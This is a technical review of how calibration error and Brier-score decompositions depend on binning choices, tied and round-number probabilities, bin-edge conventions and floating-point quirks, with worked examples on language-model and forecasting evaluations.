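Many comparisons use few questions. *CHAIN* (2026) tests a forecasting method on eight sets of questions, including some from KalshiBench. The published accuracies are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 questions per set, or about 13 per bin if ten bins were equally full. The method had the lowest calibration error with both equal-width and equal-mass bins, so its first place does not depend on which of the two rules is used.

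### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Some forecasting studies report the Brier score and split it into parts instead of calculating an ECE. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, without giving them news or prices. On the questions that resolved after 30 June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234. Forecasting the "yes" rate for every question scored 0.216, only slightly worse than the Claude models.

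To split the score, the evaluator first groups the forecasts. If all forecasts in each group are equal, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar p_b - \bar z_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar z_b - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar z(1 - \bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $\bar z$ is the share of all events that happened. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the groups differ in how often their events happened, so higher is better. A forecaster who always states the same number has a resolution of zero. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half the events happen.

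The reliability term is the square of the RMS calibration error on the same groups. Yang and colleagues call it the ECE in a footnote, but the ECE averages absolute gaps rather than squared ones. Two forecasters can have the same ECE and different reliability terms if one's errors are concentrated in a few groups.

For models A and B, with one group for each stated value, the parts are:

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
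|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0064 | 0.0030 | 0.0694 | 0.0728 |
| B | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.1018 | 0.1028 |

B is better calibrated but has a worse Brier score, mainly because it gave more wrong answers and so has a larger uncertainty term. Unfolded forecasts of the same events all have the same uncertainty term, so their Brier scores differ only because of reliability and resolution. After folding, the uncertainty term can again differ between models, because each model has its own set of right and wrong calls.

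Li and colleagues report the reliability and resolution of Claude Opus's forecasts. On questions that resolved by the end of 2024, many of which its training data may have covered, reliability was 0.023 and resolution was 0.048. On the later questions, both were lower, at 0.012 and 0.034. The model was thus better calibrated on events outside its training data, but its forecasts distinguished less well between likely and unlikely events. The reliability values correspond to RMS errors of about 0.15 and 0.11.

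Li and colleagues do not state how they binned the forecasts. The Brier scores they list beside the three parts of the score, 0.207 and 0.193, differ slightly from those they give elsewhere for the two versions of Opus. Binning could cause this difference if they calculated the listed scores by adding up the three parts.

### When forecasts within a bin differ

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) gives the three-part formula for the Brier score in its original form, with outcomes grouped by exact forecast value. If a bin contains different forecasts, the formula is no longer exact and gives the score the forecaster would have received by stating the bin's average forecast every time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov present the formula as an equality for any bins, although their proof replaces each forecast with the average forecast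 in its bin.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the missing terms. Within each bin, the mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Expanding that variance gives a term for the outcomes, which leads to resolution and uncertainty, and two further terms:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathrm{REL} - \mathrm{RES} + \mathrm{UNC} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_b \sum_{i \in b}(p_i - \bar p_b)^2}_{\text{within-bin variance}} - \underbrace{\frac{2}{N}\sum_b \sum_{i \in b}(z_i - \bar z_b)(p_i - \bar p_b)}_{\text{within-bin covariance}}.$$

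The variance term is larger when forecasts in the same bin are further apart. The covariance term, which includes the factor of two, is positive when events with higher forecasts happen more often than others in the same bin. Both terms are zero if all forecasts in each bin are equal.

Stephenson and colleagues tested the formula on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The forecasts could take any value between 0 and 1, and their Brier score was 0.19. With only a few bins, the sum of the score's three usual parts was up to 25% too high, because binning hid some of the forecasts' ability to separate warm from cold cases. Stephenson and colleagues left open whether the sum is always too high.

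The sum of the three parts can also be too low, as it is for Model A. With all 400 of its answers in one bin, the average stated probability and the accuracy are both 0.925. Reliability and resolution are then zero, and the sum is 0.0694, less than the true Brier score of 0.0728. The sum leaves out the within-bin variance, which is 0.0006, and the covariance term, which is −0.0028 because Model A was right less often at 0.95 than at 0.90. Adding the variance and subtracting the covariance term gives the true score.

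Stephenson and colleagues suggest combining the two extra terms with resolution, so that three parts again add up to the Brier score. The combined term depends less on bin width than ordinary resolution. But the reliability term still depends on the bins. For A, it is 0.0064 with two bins and zero with one. Decompositions based on a monotone fit instead use the data to form the bins.

Binning was simpler for weather forecasts because forecasters used a fixed set of probabilities. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes an experiment in St. Louis in the winter of 1972–73 in which 14 forecasters chose the chance of rain at a given point from 13 values: 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, then steps of ten up to 100%. Early studies of such forecasts put each value in its own bin, so they had no within-bin terms to correct for.

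Evaluators of language models can also often give each distinct stated probability its own bin. Dai and Wang counted 15 to 28 different values per model, which suggests that stated probabilities repeat often, although Yang and colleagues justify their bins on the grounds that exact repeats are rare. With 300 forecasts, 20 distinct values would give bins of 15 forecasts on average. Binning this way removes the within-bin terms, but the observed frequencies would be noisier than in ten bins of 30 forecasts each.

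## Why the score changes when bins are merged or split

Merging two bins can lower the ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. Splitting a bin can raise it by separating errors that had cancelled, or by leaving so few predictions in each new bin that the observed frequencies differ from the stated probabilities by chance. Readers cannot tell from the score alone which of these caused the increase.

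### Merging bins

For each bin, let $D_b$ be the number of true claims minus the number that the stated probabilities imply:

$$D_b = \sum_{i \in b} (z_i - p_i) = n_b(\bar z_b - \bar p_b), \qquad \mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b |D_b|.$$

Merging bins 1 and 2 replaces $|D_1| + |D_2|$ with $|D_1 + D_2|$ and leaves the other bins alone. By the triangle inequality,

$$|D_1 + D_2| \le |D_1| + |D_2|,$$

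so merging can never raise the ECE of a given sample. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same sign, the ECE stays the same. If they have opposite signs, it falls by twice the smaller of the two amounts, divided by $N$.

Model A stated a probability of 0.90 for 200 answers, so 180 should have been correct. In fact 196 were, a surplus of 16. Its answers at 0.95 have a deficit of 16. Model B has a deficit of 8 at both values.

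| Model | $D$ at 0.90 | $D$ at 0.95 | ECE, two groups | ECE, one bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +16 | −16 | 32/400 = 0.08 | 0/400 = 0 |
| B | −8 | −8 | 16/400 = 0.04 | 16/400 = 0.04 |

The inequality applies only when one set of bins is made by merging bins in the other. Going from 20 equal-width bins to 10 merges them in pairs, so the ECE cannot rise. Going from 15 to 10 moves the edges, so the ECE can rise or fall. Suppose a model states 0.68 for 100 claims, of which 78 are true, and 0.72 for another 100, of which 62 are true. Ten equal-width bins separate the two values and give an ECE of 0.10. With 15 bins, both values fall in the bin between 0.667 and 0.733, and the ECE is zero.

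### When every group errs in the same direction

If no group has a surplus, or no group has a deficit, there is nothing to cancel. The absolute values then add up to the absolute value of the total:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\sum_b D_b\Bigr| = |\bar z - \bar p|.$$

If a model is overconfident at every value it states, its ECE equals its mean stated probability minus its accuracy. Model B's mean stated probability is 0.925 and its accuracy is 0.885, so its ECE is 0.04 under any binning that puts equal values in the same bin.

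Equal-mass bins can separate answers with the same stated probability. In bins of 40, B's answers at 0.95 fill five bins, each of which would average 38 correct answers if B were calibrated. B averages 36.4, but one bin may happen to have 39. Its surplus no longer offsets the shortfalls in the other bins, so the ECE rises above 0.04.

### The RMS version

The RMS error is more sensitive to merging. Write $g_b = \bar z_b - \bar p_b$ for the signed gap in a bin. The average of the squared gaps equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the gaps across bins:

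$$\mathrm{RMS}^2 = (\bar z - \bar p)^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\bigl(g_b - (\bar z - \bar p)\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the same for all bins, so the choice of bins affects only the second. If two bins hold shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of the predictions, merging them lowers the squared error by

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1 + w_2}(g_1 - g_2)^2.$$

Merging two bins lowers the RMS error whenever their gaps differ, even if the gaps have the same sign. For example, merging two bins that hold equal numbers of predictions and have gaps of +0.02 and +0.14 lowers the RMS error from 0.10 to 0.08 but leaves the ECE at 0.08.

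Merging bins changes the RMS calibration error less when the average gap between stated probability and accuracy is large, given the same variation in gaps across bins. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1's stated probabilities were on average 85 points above its accuracy. If its gaps varied across bins with a standard deviation of 10 points, the RMS error would be 85.6, and merging all the bins into one would lower it to 85. For a model with an average gap of 5 points and the same variation, the merge would lower the error from 11.2 to 5.

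### Underestimation in large samples

A larger sample does not stop gaps within a bin from cancelling. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned error cannot exceed the true calibration error, which compares each stated probability with how often the outcome occurs when exactly that probability is stated. Their proof covers both absolute and squared gaps. It also implies that, with unlimited data, splitting bins further never moves the binned error away from the true one.

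The binned error can be much smaller than the true error. For any bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. All the model's outputs are close to 0.5. Within each bin, the claims with lower outputs are all true and those with higher outputs are all false, in proportions that make the bin's average output equal its share of true claims.

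*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives a similar example. In one version, outputs are spread evenly from 0.48 to 0.52. Claims in the middle half of that range are always true, and the rest are always false. The true ECE is 0.5, but two bins that meet at 0.5 give an ECE of 0.01.

Real models are unlikely to behave like this, but Kumar and colleagues also found underestimation in an image classifier. They used a standard method to recalibrate a network that labelled 64.3% of images correctly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured its RMS error on 25,000 images with different numbers of equal-mass bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, the RMS error also rose with the number of bins, but the results for ECE were inconclusive.

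For stated probabilities, distinct-value grouping avoids this problem because it never groups unequal probabilities together, so it gives the true error in a large enough sample. For outputs that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a useful upper limit on the true ECE without assumptions about the data. However large the sample, the limit would have to be at least as large as the average absolute difference between individual predictions and their outcomes.

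### Chance differences in small bins

In practice, groups are often small, and chance then pushes the score up. Suppose a model states $p$ for $n$ claims, and each claim is independently true with probability $p$. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ and will rarely equal $p$ exactly. The ECE counts a deviation in either direction as a positive gap. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so

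$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar z - p| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

If a group of independent claims is perfectly calibrated at $p = 0.9$, the expected absolute gap between the stated probability and the fraction of claims that are true is about 0.024 for 100 claims and 0.0076 for 1,000. With 100 claims, the expected gap is about 0.040 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.008 at $p = 0.99$. These figures use a normal approximation, which is slightly too high for small groups. For ten claims at $p = 0.9$, it gives 0.076, while the exact value is 0.070.

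If an evaluator divides $N$ predictions into $B$ equal-mass bins of $N/B$ predictions each, the expected ECE from chance grows with the square root of $B$. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 0.90 for 1,000 answers. In a single bin, these answers have an expected ECE of 0.0076. Splitting the same answers into ten bins of 100 raises the expected ECE to 0.024, because chance surpluses and deficits of correct answers in different bins no longer cancel. With one answer per bin, each correct answer has a gap of 0.1 and each wrong answer a gap of 0.9, so the expected ECE is 0.18.

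Chance can produce a sizeable ECE in tests of forecasts, even for a perfectly calibrated model. KalshiBench has 300 forecasts in ten bins. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2, as is typical when the Brier score is near 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of up to about 0.065 on that test. The best measured ECE was 0.120.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for bins fixed in advance, chance never lowers the measured ECE on average. The average is at most $\sqrt{B/N}$ above the binned ECE with unlimited data, where $B$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the number of questions. This limit is 0.18 for KalshiBench's ten bins and 300 questions, but it allows for the worst case and the actual bias is often far smaller.

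For the RMS version, the expected squared gap in a perfectly calibrated group is exactly $p(1-p)/n$. The group's weight in the score is $n/N$, so $n$ cancels and each group adds $p(1-p)/N$ to the squared error, whatever its size. Over $B$ bins,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{RMS}^2] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b,$$

where $v_b$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ in bin $b$. Kumar and colleagues describe the same accumulation: each bin contributes a bias on the order of $1/N$, so the total is on the order of $B/N$.

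This bias could explain part of the rise they saw on ImageNet. With 25,000 images and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.15, chance alone would produce an uncorrected RMS error of about 0.009 with 15 bins and 0.024 with 100. Corrected estimators, which Kumar and colleagues took from earlier work in meteorology, subtract an estimate of this error.

### Why well-calibrated models are affected most

Sampling bias is largest when the true error is zero. Only the stated probability changes in the table below. In every case, 90% of the claims are true and the evaluator uses many bins of 100 claims each.

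| Stated probability | True gap | Expected ECE | Typical RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.050 |
| 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

When the true gap is large, chance makes the measured gap too large in some bins and too small in others, and these errors cancel out when the ECE averages over bins. Chance raises the ECE only when it moves an observed frequency to the other side of the stated probability. At a true gap of 0.08, this almost never happens in a bin of 100 predictions.

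When gaps are squared, chance variation in the observed frequency always adds to the expected squared gap, but it matters less as the true gap grows. The expected squared gap equals the square of the true gap plus the variance of the observed frequency. For a true gap of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.03, its square root is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.03^2} = 0.085$.

Large errors on Humanity's Last Exam mostly reflect real miscalibration. Chance variation in its bins of 100 answers is at most 5 points, and removing that much from an RMS error of 20 points would leave $\sqrt{20^2 - 5^2} = 19.4$ points. An error of 5 points on the same test could come entirely from chance.

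### Simulations with a known true error

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias with simulated data in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*. They fitted curves to the confidence scores and accuracies of ten image classifiers, then drew artificial samples from those curves so that they could calculate the true error and compare it with the measured one. The paper calls its calibration scores ECE, but they use squared gaps and are therefore RMS errors.

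Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed the distribution of those from a network tested on CIFAR-10. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions and measured the calibration error of each sample with 15 equal-width bins. The measured error was consistently well above zero.

In tests that varied the true error, a measured error of 12% on 200 predictions could mean a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the model's confidence scores were distributed. With 5,000 predictions, a perfectly calibrated model could still appear to have an error of 2%.

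The formula for squared gaps gives similar numbers. If the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6. With 15 bins, the RMS error from chance is then about $\sqrt{15/(6 \times 200)} = 0.112$ for 200 predictions and 0.022 for 5,000. If the measured error for 200 predictions is 0.12, subtracting the square of the chance error leaves $\sqrt{0.12^2 - 0.0125} = 0.044$, which is close to the lower of the two true errors.

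Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins overall. The formula suggests this is because every occupied bin adds $v_b/N$ to the squared error, regardless of how many predictions it holds. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the average score was about 0.98, so nearly all predictions fell in the top equal-width bin and a few were scattered over the bins below. A bin near 0.5 with a single prediction adds about 0.25/200, far more than the top bin, where $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. Most equal-mass bins were near the top of the scale, where each adds very little.

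For the distribution Roelofs and colleagues fitted, this calculation gives an RMS error from chance of roughly 0.07 with 15 equal-width bins and 0.03 with 15 equal-mass bins. Stated probabilities for factual answers also cluster near the top of the scale, so equal-mass bins may reduce bias for them too, but tied values complicate the comparison.

With equal-width bins, the size of the bias for the CIFAR-10 classifiers grew with the sample. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that larger samples begin to fill the sparse lower bins, whose frequencies are poor estimates. Equal-mass bins cannot have this problem because each holds about the same number of predictions.

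Sampling bias also makes small errors hard to detect. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often a test that wrongly rejects 5% of perfectly calibrated models would detect a miscalibrated one. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, only errors above 10% were detected reliably. Models A and B have 400 answers each, and their RMS errors of 0.08 and 0.04 are both below 10%. However, the simulated predictions covered the whole scale, and frequencies near 0.9 vary less, so errors as large as A's are easier to detect than this result suggests.

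### Both effects in Model A

Suppose Model A's observed frequencies, 0.98 and 0.87, are its true ones. The table compares its expected ECE in new samples of 400 answers with that of a perfectly calibrated model that states the same probabilities. Each bin contains a single stated value, except when there is only one bin.

| Bins | Answers per bin | Expected ECE, Model A | Expected ECE, calibrated model |
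|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.094 | 0.065 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.142 | 0.138 |

A's true ECE is 0.08, and the calibrated model's is zero. With one bin, A's errors cancel, and its expected score is the same as the calibrated model's. With two bins, the scores are clearly different. Splitting the answers further raises the calibrated model's score much faster than A's, because A's bins already have large gaps between stated probability and accuracy. With one answer per bin, the two scores are almost equal again, since each gap then depends mainly on whether a single answer was right.

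## Round-number probabilities: bin edges, ties and empty bins

When language models state probabilities, they mostly use a few round numbers, and many of these lie exactly on the edge between two bins. The rule for edge values can therefore determine which bin hundreds of answers go in. With equal-mass bins, the problem is instead that large blocks of identical values have to be divided between bins.

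### How few numbers models state

Dai and Wang tested six models on the scale from 0 to 100. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers | Share of the three commonest values | Distinct values | Accuracy at the commonest value |
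|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Across the six models, 88.7% to 96.5% of stated probabilities were multiples of 5%. Each model was overconfident at the probability it stated most often, by 10 to 29 percentage points.

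More random sampling does not remove the preference for round numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1, the share of multiples of five among GPT-5.2's stated numbers on MMLU fell only from 94.2% to 88.1%. Unusual scales weaken the preference more. On a scale from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's numbers were multiples of five. Most round numbers also no longer lie on bin edges, since 70, for example, becomes 70/73, or 0.959. But the stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones less well on that scale, so an unusual scale is a poor remedy.

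### Round numbers on bin edges

Ten equal-width bins have an edge at every multiple of 10%. A stated 90% goes into the bin from 90% to 100% if bins include their lower edge (closed on the left), or the bin from 80% to 90% if they include their upper edge (closed on the right). The outermost bins normally include 0% and 100% under both conventions.

The convention hardly matters for outputs that vary continuously, because almost none of them equals an edge exactly, but it determines the bin of more than a third of Llama 4 Maverick's answers. The next table shows how each convention groups the five highest multiples of five, with slashes between bins, and how it affects models A and B.

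| Bins | Closed on the | Grouping of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100% | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | left | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 5 | right | 80 / 85, 90, 95, 100 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | left | 80, 85 / 90, 95, 100 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | right | 80 / 85, 90 / 95, 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 15 | left | 80, 85 / 90 / 95, 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 15 | right | 80 / 85 / 90 / 95, 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
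| 20 | left | 80 / 85 / 90 / 95, 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 20 | right | 80 / 85 / 90 / 95 / 100 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

With ten bins, model A looks perfectly calibrated under one bin-edge convention and has twice model B's error under the other. B's score is the same under both because its errors don't cancel when its two values are put in the same bin.

Only the bins in the last row separate 95% from 100%, which overconfident models often state. There are 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, so 20 bins must put at least two of them together. Bins closed on the left combine 95% with 100%, and bins closed on the right combine 0% with 5%. Closing bins on the right loses less information for factual answers, which mostly have high stated probabilities, while closing them on the left loses less for forecasts of unlikely events.

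Papers often don't state which bin a probability on an edge belongs to. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, define their equal-width bins as closed on the right and put 0 in the first bin. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* scores stated probabilities using ten bins and warns that other binning schemes may change its values, but it doesn't specify which side of each bin is closed.

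### Rounding errors in computed edges

A program may not apply the stated convention exactly, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. An edge that should be 0.7 can come out slightly too high. In *np arange s weird behavior*, Ten calculated edges a tenth apart with NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and three of them came out as 0.30000000000000004, 0.6000000000000001 and 0.7000000000000001. If each bin includes its lower edge, a value of 0.7 then falls one bin too low. A participant in the NumPy mailing-list thread *numpy.histogram not giving expected results* warns that values exactly on bin boundaries are likely to be "uncertain".

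The same error can change A's score with 20 bins. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 19 × 0.05 is 0.9500000000000001. If a program calculates its edges this way and closes its bins on the left, 0.95 falls below the top bin's lower edge and goes into the same bin as 0.90. A's ECE is then 0 instead of the 0.08 in the table.

Bins closed on the right avoid this error, since 0.95 belongs below that edge anyway. They can still put a value in the wrong bin if the program mixes two levels of precision. Single-precision arithmetic stores 0.9 as about 0.89999998, so a double-precision 0.90 lies just above a single-precision edge. With ten bins, 0.90 would then fall in the same bin as 0.95, and A would again score 0.

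TorchMetrics, the library with the 15-bin default, had a bug of this kind, which the user mshergad reported in *for BinaryCalibrationError the n_bins needs to be 1 less than actual*. In the discussion, a developer scored 12 predictions with 100 bins and got an ECE of 0.4183 from TorchMetrics, while another library gave 0.4733. TorchMetrics had calculated in single precision, although the predictions were in double precision. Two of the predictions were 0.33, for an outcome of 0, and 0.34, for an outcome of 1. If these two share a bin, their errors partly cancel and the ECE is 0.4183. Version 1.0.2 of TorchMetrics, released in August 2023, fixed the bug.

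Some programs shift the bin edges slightly to make the result predictable. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics* includes an adjustment of 0.0000001 "to avoid numerical issues at bin boundaries". An older version of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, stretched its equal-width edges by one part in 100 million. In that code, which is still available in Debian's *calibration.py*, each bin includes its lower edge, but the stretch moves the edge at 0.9 slightly above 0.90. A stated 90% then goes into the lower bin, as it would if each bin included its upper edge instead.

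When a model states whole percentages, a simpler solution is to bin them as integers, so that 95 is compared with an edge of 95 exactly, and divide by 100 afterwards. After Tianlun (2026) reported misplaced values in MATLAB in *histogram gives a wrong result*, another user suggested binning whole numbers from 0 to 100 instead of fractions. Tianlun objected that real data cannot always be converted to integers, but whole percentages are already integers.

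### Stated probabilities of 0% and 100%

Some programs assign a stated 0% or 100% to no bin. Microsoft's *Source code for InnerEye.ML.models.losses.ece* requires a probability to be strictly above the lower edge of its bin, so a probability of exactly 0 falls in no bin. This doesn't affect the classifiers the code was written for, because the code scores their highest class probability, which cannot be zero. It can distort the ECE if someone reuses the code for event forecasts. For example, if a model gives 100 of 400 events a probability of 0% and ten of the 100 happen, these forecasts should add 0.025 to the ECE. The code leaves them out of every bin but still counts them in the total, so they add nothing.

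LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*, written for language models, includes both edges in the first bin, so it keeps probabilities of exactly 0%. The newer scikit-learn code in Debian's *calibration.py* also keeps both 0% and 100%.

The Python package Caliber has the opposite gap and leaves out probabilities stated as 100%. This happens because it uses NumPy's `digitize` function, which places a value on the last edge outside the bins. NumPy's `histogram` function puts the same value in the last bin. Lightrun's *digitize is not the inverse of histogram (right limit treated differently)* describes this difference.

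| Code | Default number of equal-width bins | Closed on the | Bin for 0% | Bin for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 15 | right | none | last |
| LM-Polygraph | 20 | right | first | last |
| scikit-learn, newer Debian copy | 5 | right | first | last |
| Caliber | 10 | left | first | none |

Leaving out answers stated at 100% would remove most of the calibration error for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% for 68.4% of its answers and was right on 79% of those, so they contribute about 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of the total ECE of 0.15 that Dai and Wang measured.

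### Equal-mass bins and ties

Equal-mass bins have no fixed edges, but they have to split blocks of equal values. Lu and colleagues define the bins by rank in the sorted list, and TorchUncertainty's `adaptive_calibration_error` module sorts by confidence alone before it forms bins. Like the AssertBench routine, neither has a rule for ties.

Cutting 1,000 equal forecasts into ten bins of 100 roughly triples the sampling bias. The score of a given set of answers can also vary with their order. Suppose a model states 0.90 for 1,000 answers and exactly 900 are right. In a single bin, the ECE is zero. In ten bins of 100, it depends on how the 100 wrong answers are distributed:

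| Order of the tied answers | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ten wrong answers in every bin | 0 |
| Random order | about 0.023 |
| All right answers first, then all wrong ones | 0.18 |

A program that sorts pairs of stated probability and outcome may accidentally break ties by outcome, separating right answers from wrong ones that have the same stated probability. Lu and colleagues prevent this by requiring that a binning rule not depend on the outcomes.

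A sort that keeps tied answers in their original order makes the score reproducible, but that order may carry information. Suppose every answer is stated at 90%, and the file lists 500 mathematics questions, with 400 right answers, before 500 history questions, all with right answers. The first five bins then have an observed frequency of 0.80 and the last five a frequency of 1.00, so the ECE is 0.10. This reflects a difference between subjects, which may be worth knowing, but the answers satisfy the calibration formula because 90% of all claims stated at 90% are true.

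The order of tied answers also affects the ECE of models A and B. In bins of 40 answers, A's ECE can range from 0.08 to 0.12, and B's from 0.04 to 0.16. Averaging the scores over many shuffles of the ties removes the effect of the file's order, but the average still includes the extra sampling bias from splitting tied answers across bins.

Fixed bins keep identical forecasts together, which gives an advantage to models that repeat the same probabilities. Lu and colleagues compare a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event with one who always states one half. With $n$ events whose true probabilities are spread evenly over the scale and $m$ fixed bins, the first forecaster has a sampling error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. The second has an error of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, because all the forecasts fall into one bin. If rank-based bins split the constant forecasts into $m$ groups, their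 sampling error also becomes of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, so splitting ties removes the advantage only by adding noise to the second forecaster's score.

### Programs that keep ties together

Some programs that offer equal-mass bins do not produce bins of equal size. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *calibration_curve*, quantile bins have "the same number of samples". But the newer code in the Debian archive uses percentiles of the stated probabilities as bin edges, so equal values always stay in the same bin, which can make the bins unequal in size.

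For model A, ten such bins would have 11 edges, with five at 0.90, one at 0.925 and five at 0.95. Instead of ten bins of 40 answers, the evaluator gets one bin with the 200 answers at 0.90, another with the 200 at 0.95, and eight empty bins. The result is the same as distinct-value grouping. Rare values are less likely to keep their own group. If a model states 0.90 for 20 answers, 0.92 for another 20 and 0.95 for 360, the first two values share a bin.

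Two evaluators can therefore both report using ten equal-mass bins but group the probabilities differently. When many probabilities are tied, a program that bins by rank creates ten groups but splits the ties between them arbitrarily, while a program that bins by percentile keeps tied probabilities together and creates fewer groups.

### Empty and sparse bins

Dai and Wang argue that clustering makes ECE unreliable because most bins are sparse or empty. Empty bins have no weight in the score, but they make the number of bins a poor description of the calculation. For example, if a model states only 90%, 95% and 100%, ten bins closed on the left put every answer into the top bin, so the ECE is the same as with a single bin.

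Clustering also limits how much sampling bias extra equal-width bins can add. The bias stops growing once each value has its own bin. A model that uses 21 values can fill at most 21 bins, even if the evaluator creates 1,000.

Sparse bins are a bigger problem than empty ones. GPT-5.2 used 23 values on the 1,000 MMLU questions, and three of them covered 83.2% of its answers. The other 20 shared 168 answers, or about eight each. If a perfectly calibrated model had the same pattern, with the common values near 0.95 and the rare ones near 0.7, its expected ECE with distinct-value grouping would be about 0.03. The rare values would account for roughly 0.02 of that, although they make up a sixth of the answers.

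### Equal-width and equal-mass scores on MMLU

Dai and Wang calculated the ECE of two models on MMLU with ten equal-width bins and again with ten equal-mass bins. They repeated the test with a scale from 0 to 20.

| Model | Scale | Equal-width | Equal-mass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 | 0.037 |
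| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

On the usual scale, changing the binning rule lowered the score by about a third for both models, even though their answers and stated probabilities stayed the same. Dai and Wang do not say how they assigned tied values to their equal-mass bins.

The equal-mass scores must be lower because the equal-mass bins combined answers that the equal-width bins kept apart and that had errors in opposite directions. Cutting large blocks of answers into separate bins cannot explain the lower scores, because splitting a bin never lowers the ECE of a given sample. The combining most likely happened among the rare, low values. GPT-5.2 stated a probability of 95% for about 408 of its 1,000 answers, enough to fill at least three equal-mass bins. The 168 answers outside its three most common values would nearly fit into two bins, even if they ranged widely.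 The equal-mass score is therefore not necessarily closer to the true error, since it may be lower because errors at the bottom of the scale cancel out.

The differences were smaller on the 0–20 scale, which Dai and Wang attribute to a more even spread of values. On this scale, 61.3% of GPT-5.2's numbers were multiples of five, compared with 94.2% on the usual one. But many values still fall on bin edges, because each step on the shorter scale equals 5%. With ten equal-width bins, every even number lies on an edge, and with 20 bins, every number does.

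### Inconsistent figures

The paper's text gives a relative difference in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, but the corresponding table shows a rise from 0.082 to 0.102, which is 24%. For Llama 4 Maverick, going from 10 to 20 bins raised the ECE from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%, although the order of the three scales tested stayed the same.

Two tables also give different values for GPT-5.2's ECE with ten bins on the 0–20 scale, 0.054 and 0.051. This 0.003 gap is half the 0.006 difference between equal-width and equal-mass bins on that scale. A third table gives GPT-5.2's MMLU score on the usual scale as 0.07 instead of 0.082.

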